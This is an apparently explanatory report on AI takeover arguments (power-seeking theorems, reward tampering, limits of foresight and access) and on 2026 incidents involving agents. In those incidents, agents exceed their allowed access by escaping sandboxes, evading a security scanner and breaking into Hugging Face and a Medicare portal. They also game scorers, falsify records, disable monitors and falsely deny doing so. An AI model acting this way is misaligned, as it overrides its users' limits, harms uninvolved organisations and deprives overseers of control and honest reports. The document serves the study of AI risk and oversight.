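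Thorstad thinks that developers are unlikely to build an agent with such a serious defect. He discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that most known cases of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. A model that has learned from a large share of human writing could explain why this is a mistake.

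The chat with GPT-4o is good evidence that the model understands the request, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do under strong pressure to get results. OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks even though it could tell METR that users wouldn't want this. Cheating on a programming test is far from infecting everyone with cancer, and no experiment shows how often a system willing to do the first would do the second.

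Thorstad's strongest claim is also about a wide range of agents, but a catastrophe might need only one. If developers released 1,000 powerful agents, each with an independent 0.1% chance of having a catastrophically wrong goal, the chance that at least one had such a goal would be 63%. The others might be able to stop it, unless they were copies with the same fault.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

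In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove mathematically that most goals give an agent reason to gain power. They modelled the world as a finite set of states. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, receives a reward in each state, and always follows the best possible policy for its reward function.

They defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

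POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from *s* onward, and R(s) is the reward for *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After a permanent shutdown, the agent stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. If it can choose between two states and remain in either, it takes the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. If it can remain in only one of the two and must return there after each visit to the other, its power is about 7/12 when γ is close to 1. Having more options gives the agent more power, even though nobody has specified its goal.

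The theorems concern which actions "most" reward functions favour. Action A is at least as good as action B for "most" reward functions if, among all the versions of any reward function made by shuffling which states get which rewards, at least as many favour A as favour B. For example, suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in any of 100 states, each with a different reward. The agent heads for the state with the highest reward. If one of the states is shutdown, it has the highest reward in only 1% of the shuffled versions, so the agent avoids it in the other 99%.

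Turner and colleagues proved a more general version. If one group of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another group, with different states substituted, most reward functions favour the larger group, as long as neither group overlaps with the remaining outcomes. In the video game *Pac-Man*, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, although hardly any of them resemble the game's score.

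Keeping options open can have harmless or even welcome effects. The same work suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because it can't undo the damage later.

The theorems cover only perfect policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend further, but they only conjecture the most alarming one, that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from other agents. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so an arbitrary one isn't necessarily a good guide to what people will build.

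### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad objects that the theorems support only the claim that an agent would avoid shutdown, not the much stronger claim that it would try to take over the world. An agent might avoid shutdown to protect whales, for example. Resistance to shutdown would make a dangerous goal harder to correct, but it doesn't show that the agent's goal is dangerous.

He also proposes a test of the counting method. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. In each of these states it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 900 states and the rest of the world has 99, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in about 90% of the shuffled versions. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever, and designers would have an easy way to make them safe.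 If agents would recognise that all the sheep-counting states are equally pointless, counting states does not reliably predict their behaviour.

Agents seem likely to recognise this. A paperclip maximiser would avoid both the 900 states and a shutdown, because it gets no paperclips in any of those states or after a shutdown. This reason depends on its particular goal. Dreamland therefore weakens the inference from the number of states, but leaves arguments about specific goals, such as making paperclips, intact.

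In another of Thorstad's examples, a man can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffled value functions that favour a crime, but he remains just as likely to help her. Similarly, training doesn't assign rewards to outcomes at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) concludes that predicting what agents will do requires assumptions about the people who design them.

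In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow found that some of Bostrom's claims hold even for randomly chosen desires: rational agents with such desires would tend to leave less to chance and to keep the desires they have. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open, but that Gallow doubts this leads to taking power from people, since a world with fewer independent people offers fewer ways to interact with them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

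Bales and his co-authors reply that Gallow's negative results have the same weakness as the theorems, because nobody will build agents by drawing desires at random. Power might be of little use for random desires but very useful for the goals that companies train agents to pursue, such as completing long projects or making money. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but warns that this idea may predict little because one can't always rank an agent's options by power.

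The theorems therefore show that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for survival. Predicting how strong that reason will be in a real system requires knowing what goals training tends to produce.

### An agent that intervenes in its own reward

Training might produce agents that pursue reward itself. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take control of the process that delivers its reward, with fatal consequences for people.

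Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article carried by The Decoder. Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Cohen says in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that the box is meant to remove the problem of measuring what people want, so any remaining failure must have another cause.

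The agent has to learn from experience where its reward comes from. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. To find out which one determines its reward, it can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1 while the box shows a lower number, it has learned that the reward depends on what the camera sees. Its best plan is then to control what the camera sees.

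An agent has reason to run the test even if it strongly expects the box to matter. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and γ is 0.99. If the camera is what matters, controlling it adds 0.4 to every later reward, for a discounted total of 0.4 × 99, or about 40. An agent that gives this explanation only a 1% chance would still give up to about 0.4 in reward to run the test, which is most of one step's reward.

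The argument has several assumptions:

- The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward over a long period, and it learns how the world produces that reward.
- It has no strong built-in conviction that the box matters and the camera doesn't.
- It plans rationally enough to run a useful test when the test costs little.
- It is able to intervene in its own feedback.
- It is possible to gain enough power to secure the reward, and a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that power.

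In this argument, the wrong goal arises even though the box is always right. Better measurement of what people want wouldn't fix it.

Open Philanthropy objected to this kind of scenario in 2015, arguing that an agent that can give itself full reward might do so and leave the world alone. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent would still have to protect the camera for as long as possible against asteroids, cosmic rays and people who interfere. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all of it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people would have no energy left for growing food.

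How much the agent gains from this depends on its horizon. If it receives 1 per step until something breaks the camera, and the chance of a break at each step is *h*, its total expected reward is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

For an agent with γ = 0.99, the total is about 91 when the risk *h* is one in a thousand, 99 when it is one in ten thousand and 99.9 when it is one in a hundred thousand, out of a maximum of 100. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the maximum is 2, and removing a one-in-a-thousand risk adds only 0.002, so it has very little reason to build a fortress.

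The gains for the far-sighted agent also shrink quickly. Once the risk is down to one in a hundred thousand, the agent can gain at most another 0.1. If seizing one more power station carried a 1% chance that people would switch the agent off, it would lose about 1 on average by trying, so it would do better to leave the station alone. But this protects people only while they can switch the agent off, and their ability to do so is one of the dangers to the camera. Harmless tampering is most plausible for an agent that has a short horizon or that people can still control.

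Thorstad also objects that training an agent with a reward function needn't make reward its goal. The agent may learn to pursue something else, like the one that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. The growth of reward-seeking in versions of o3 is some evidence that the first assumption can hold approximately, but those models weren't planning to secure reward for ever. Developers may also be able to deliberately design agents that violate the assumptions. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, propose design principles meant to remove the incentive to tamper. Cohen and Hutter invite researchers to find agents that violate their assumptions, and suggest that governments might ban some of the agents that satisfy them.

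### How much foresight helps in a chaotic world

An agent with strong incentives to seize power may still be unable to do it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range planning, because beyond a certain point no one can predict what the world will do.

If the errors in a weather forecast double every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten days. An agent planning a company's next decade faces similar uncertainty about customers, rivals and governments. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

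They support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average for Swedish men, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is rather weak evidence about AI, since all these people are within the ordinary human range. In the same data, the heads of larger companies also had higher scores, from about 0.4 for the smallest group to 0.85 for the largest.

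More importantly, Barak and Edelman argue that people wouldn't face a long-term planning agent unaided. They would have AI systems with short-term goals to write secure software, detect intrusions and analyse the agent's moves. People would therefore lose control only if, in several key fields, the only powerful AIs were those with long-term goals. Barak and Edelman doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have an overwhelming advantage over one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers.

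They also doubt that training on short tasks would produce long-term goals. A language model trained to predict the next word could write "blah" over and over, which would make its first few predictions bad but its later ones very easy. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. They also argue that training directly on long tasks is difficult, because a system that can reach a dead end at any step will rarely get far enough to receive a useful reward.

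Part of this argument is out of date. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but developers now routinely use it to train agents for long programming tasks. Some Claude models have also planned beyond the end of an episode to protect their goals.

Chaos also gives people only limited protection against an agent, because a plan for gaining power doesn't have to foresee every move for ten years. An agent could earn money, copy itself, gain access to more computers and decide later how to use these resources. They are especially valuable when the future is uncertain, just as savings are most useful to someone who doesn't know what will go wrong. An agent can also revise its plan as events unfold, or act to make events more predictable, which fits the tendency Gallow found.

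A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that gave it a large advantage, so the essay would have to show that no such strategy exists. That standard is too strict for a claim about what is likely. But Bales and his co-authors describe ways for AIs to gain power that depend little on foresight. Software is easy to copy, so capable AIs could become very numerous, and people might hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful. Barak and Edelman's argument makes a takeover by brilliant strategy seem less likely. Their case against a takeover by speed, numbers or hacking depends on whether the people defending themselves have equally good AI systems and can trust them.

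### Access and recovery

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether anyone would give a dangerous agent enough access to cause a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects spread over decades as organisations changed how they worked. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that people can limit that power even if its capability keeps growing.

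Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a paperclip maximiser would never get as far as running the world's industry, because a system has to perform reliably in many minor jobs before people trust it with an important one. A system that takes its goals too literally should fail early. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. That would limit two abilities an agent might use to gain access it hasn't been given.

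Gradual trust protects people against an agent that behaves badly whenever it has a bad goal, but less against one that behaves well to gain more access, or that can first do serious damage only after it has been given more access. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that an agent might be deceptive but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on. Bales and his co-authors are less confident. Competing companies or governments may extend an agent's access before they have good evidence that it is safe, and some people may not take the danger seriously.

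Even a powerful agent with wide access might do damage that people can repair. Recovery becomes much harder if the agent has copies on computers that its operators don't control, if it has taken over resources that people need to resist it, or if the damage is permanent. People would also have to recognise what was happening. An agent that gradually acquired companies and influence by legal means might give them no clear moment to act.

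### A large accident without a stable goal

AI systems could also cause a catastrophe without any of them pursuing a wrong goal over a long period or having an incentive to gain power. If many organisations depend on the same confused or unreliable system, one fault can affect all of them at once. This would be catastrophic only if the system had wide access and people couldn't repair the damage in time. Broad scope adds to this risk because a system that can do many jobs will be used in many places.

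Suppose 10,000 organisations each use a copy of one agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten organisations have one each day, and the other 9,990 can help them. If every mistake has a shared cause, such as a faulty update or an unusual event that every copy mishandles, all 10,000 fail together about once in a thousand days, and none fail on the other days. The average is ten mistakes a day in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

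Something like this happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The software had no plan and did nothing to prevent repairs, and most of the organisations recovered within days.

Failures can also spread from one system to another. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and R is below 1, the total number of failures from a single fault averages

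1 / (1 − R)

This gives 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When R is 1 or above, the failures can continue until there are no more systems to affect. Agents that act on each other's messages without a person in between would tend to raise R, and their speed would leave people less time to stop the failures from spreading.

An accident would become a global catastrophe only if it did something that people couldn't undo by turning the systems off, such as starting a nuclear war or interrupting food and power supplies for months. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. An automated system with authority to respond might have launched a real attack because of this simple error. In Hägele and colleagues'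 hypothetical example of an AI that neglects a nuclear power plant, a moment of confusion would likewise be enough to cause an accident, because the AI controls something dangerous.

People can reduce this risk by using different models for critical services, introducing updates gradually and keeping manual controls that work without AI. These measures are less effective against an agent with a stable wrong goal, because it could account for them in its plans.

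## What long-running agents did in 2026

In 2026, agents working on long tasks ignored instructions, got past security controls and broke into other organisations' computers. None of these incidents was a global catastrophe, and most did little lasting damage, but they are the best evidence so far of what capable agents do when they meet an obstacle and nobody is watching closely.

### A model that kept trying

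OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a 1946 geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can affect, blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one searched for a weakness for about an hour, found one and published its results.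 OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and tried to obtain them from the private system that scored the entries. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner. It disclosed this both to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could have looked acceptable if checked on its own.

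OpenAI paused access to the model. Its staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, which it had been bad at. They also added a monitor that reviews a run as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. When they replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. In one of the missed actions, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computers and failed. The replay covered only a few situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

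OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the following weeks. But other OpenAI agents had meanwhile broken into another company during evaluations that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. OpenAI's investigators made the connection on the day the account appeared.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, known as a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had left out some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

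On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving each other messages in a shared software service, and some found a way onto the internet. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of one group of computers.

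The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and expected the scorer to reject flags not obtained by the intended method, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI put more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have passed days earlier with the flags they already had.

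Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control the process that delivers its reward. These agents did something similar on a small scale, though they were trying to get a passing score on one test, not reward for as long as possible. But some planned past the end of their own runs, arranging for information about the scorer to reach the other agents afterwards, and some took risks likely to make them fail their own tasks because the results would help the group.

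Access and credentials were useful to almost every agent on the board, whatever its task, which fits the argument about instrumental incentives. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the collective. Agents were also often confused, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause.

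Many of them recognised that the attack was wrong. One agent hesitated because it considered the attack unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and it treated this message as authorisation. METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A few refused and left, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

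People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
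| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the shared service and taken control of it | OpenAI tightened access and resumed the tests two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had discovered the break-in itself and knew that an AI system was responsible, but not which model it used. The June decision became public only in August, when OpenAI published its technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision. OpenAI had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run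 them on these tests. With hindsight, it says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The June alert shows that people also have to act on such warnings.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The agents reached real systems at a company uninvolved in the test. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain control of a service. But people could still recover. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI shut down the model that had led the attack and locked away copies of it. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

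METR's investigation was limited to seven agreed questions, mostly about 7 to 13 July. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI looked at training and found that agents had increasingly probed the computers around them during one run that contributed to the main model. For example, one task meant to teach an agent to use a website required it to set the time shown on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent broke out of the website, took control of the computer, changed the time and received a positive reward.

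### The Medicare portal and nineteen disclosures

On 19 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and read public and non-public files.

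Nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. They emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where the agency's staff found it a day later. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

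The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held aggregated statistics, but called the delay "utterly unacceptable". The agent's task was ordinary desk research, and nothing in it suggested hacking.

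In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported another case. They said they had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had known of the episode and had not disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already described, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

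On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary disclosure framework along with six cases, described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). One agent couldn't find earnings figures for a Californian county and invented them. Another had solved a problem correctly but needed an online source to cite, so it put a file on the internet and cited that. During training, an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model wrote notes telling its future self to disregard its usual constraints, including a note that it should feel "no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI found 27 examples of this.

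*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports a total of 19 cases by 16 October, dating from January to 6 October. May and June account for most of them, and OpenAI took months to find and report those. OpenAI classified two of the four newest cases as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. An AI grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training could have rewarded the intrusion. In a less severe case, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The agent had questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

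Four days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring during routine programming. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to stop the alerts. Three days later, an agent moving a program to a new version removed the program's monitor so that the code would match an example. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) report both cases. The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

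OpenAI disclosed the October cases within about two weeks, far sooner than most of the May and June cases. But the October cases happened after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, and they involved newer models.

### METR's catalogue

Anthropic has reported such cases too. In July, it said that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a wider collection of 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR began it for a study of risks in February and March 2026.

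METR grades each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task. Agents that got round routine security or monitoring fall higher up, and the top tier is for active resistance to a human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, for overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same, and for deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover.

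In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

The cases from July to October went further. METR's investigators found false entries in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts they examined, left by agents testing ways to make one action look like another. The alterations they saw were small, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors use. The two agents in October did weaken monitoring, though neither is known to have done anything else a monitor would have caught.

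### How far anyone could have predicted this

Researchers had expected this general kind of behaviour for years. Reward hacking was familiar, and METR had already measured high rates of it in o3. But OpenAI did not foresee how far agents would go, partly because earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them. A somewhat more persistent model kept trying for an hour and escaped. Pan and colleagues had seen a similar jump in behaviour in their motorway experiment.

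At Hugging Face, even the result was hard to predict. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted to pass the test would have expected them to submit the flags they had calculated. Instead, they spent days attacking other computers because they were wrong about the scorer. Vingean uncertainty assumes an agent that is good enough to reach its goal, but here supervisors also had to anticipate the agents' mistakes.

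The known cases can't show how often agents behave like this, because they are only the ones that somebody noticed and chose to publish. METR's catalogue takes 21 of its 44 incidents from reports that Anthropic published about its own models, which may reflect Anthropic's openness more than how its models behave. METR also found more than 100 successful cheats in its own evaluations and included only the most interesting ones. For most incidents, nobody has published how many comparable runs went well.

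The few published rates vary widely. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and found that each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected fewer than 1% of runs, according to AINews. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 cases in ten million runs. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on 7.8% of its tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Rates also depend heavily on circumstances. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched on ExploitGym in July, only about 1,200 used the message board, but nearly all of those active on it before the attack took part in the attack.

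Further training can make such behaviour less common. OpenAI reported that improving its long-running model on the tests built from earlier failures also made it behave more safely in actual use, and that training it to remember instructions helped it keep to them on longer runs. OpenAI gave no rates for either result.

A low rate can still matter for an agent that often has the chance to overstep. If an agent oversteps on 3% of those occasions and its choices are independent, the probability that it oversteps at least once in 20 occasions is about 46%.

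### Over-persistence or something worse

OpenAI's technical report describes the Hugging Face attack as "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. There is good evidence that impossible tasks mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The longer agents reasoned, the more likely they also were to join the board. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software used in its products, their tendency to break into other systems on ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold.

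On this reading, the agents were trying too hard to do what people had asked, and developers should teach them to stop and report that a task is impossible. Some intrusions were mistakes. In a test run by the company Irregular, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and someone had accidentally left the test connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, the model attacked the real site because it mistook it for part of the simulation.

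Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) in July that the Hugging Face incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. A month later, OpenAI and METR described how agents had tampered with their own records. Those findings show deliberate deception, but the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, so the findings don't contradict what he said about users.

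Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motivations of AI agents, was more worried by the cheating in other kinds of work. OpenAI's agents had also looked for forbidden workarounds when they couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task and a protein task. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), he compares this to a pupil who cheats in every class, not only computing. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests the agents learned this in training, where graders that failed to notice cheating would have rewarded it. Their persistence would then be partly a learned willingness to break rules when doing so is rewarded.

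Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing access to its long-running model and publishing what had happened. But when an agent gets round its restrictions to finish a task, and the user obviously doesn't want that, he considers it "the most classic alignment failure of all". He thinks this over-persistence is already the serious problem.

The October cases are harder to attribute to impossible tasks, because repairing a testing system and moving a program are routine jobs. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation", and it is developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring. Researchers could compare how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other components that are equally easy to drop. Similar rates would suggest carelessness. A much higher rate for monitors would be evidence that agents were avoiding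 oversight, and would make it less likely that the false denial on 6 October was a mistake.

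## What testing before release can and cannot show

OpenAI tested its long-running model before using it internally, but the tests missed the failures that followed. An agent that passes every test can still fail many times in use, because users run it far more often than its developer can test it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

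(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After *n* tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded.

Ten thousand test runs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.03%. If customers start a million runs a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that.

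Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. If each run lasts 27 hours, running them one after another would take more than 9,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to about 11 months, but by then the developer would probably have a newer model. A single failure would raise the number of runs needed to about 4.7 million. If the developer then retrained the model to remove the fault, the earlier runs would, strictly speaking, be evidence about a different system.

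A failure rate of one in a million runs is excellent if the failure is a wrong invoice, but not if it is a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe within a year is below 1%, testers would need to see 300 years' worth of runs without one. For an agent that runs a million times a day, that is about 110 billion runs.

Aviation, which has faced this problem for decades, commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of flawless operation, or some 340,000 years. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish reliability at this level. They also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults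 still requires too much testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, which they doubted.

Aviation authorities rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software. A safety case for an AI agent is a structured argument that the agent is safe enough for a stated use. It would likewise need more than a count of test runs without failures.

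### When tests differ from use

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the agent will do after release. Suppose the tests left out a kind of task that makes up 1% of real use, such as work with a hospital's booking system. An agent that passed every test could still fail every time on those tasks, which would mean 10,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. Further tests of the other 99% wouldn't rule this out.

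Tests can also be too short. If an agent breaks a safety rule only after condensing its history and losing the rule, and this first happens 20 hours into a run, no number of ten-hour tests will reveal it. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the mix and length of the runs a model will carry out.

Agents that influence one another break the assumption of independence. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 agents in 100 groups of 100, and the agents in each group share a message board and tend to do whatever the others do. The developer then has closer to 100 independent tests than 10,000, and the bound is 3%, not 0.03%. At OpenAI, nearly all the agents already active on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. A developer who had tested each agent alone would have learned little about this. Developers also can't test their agents in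 advance with every other company's agents.

### Evaluation awareness

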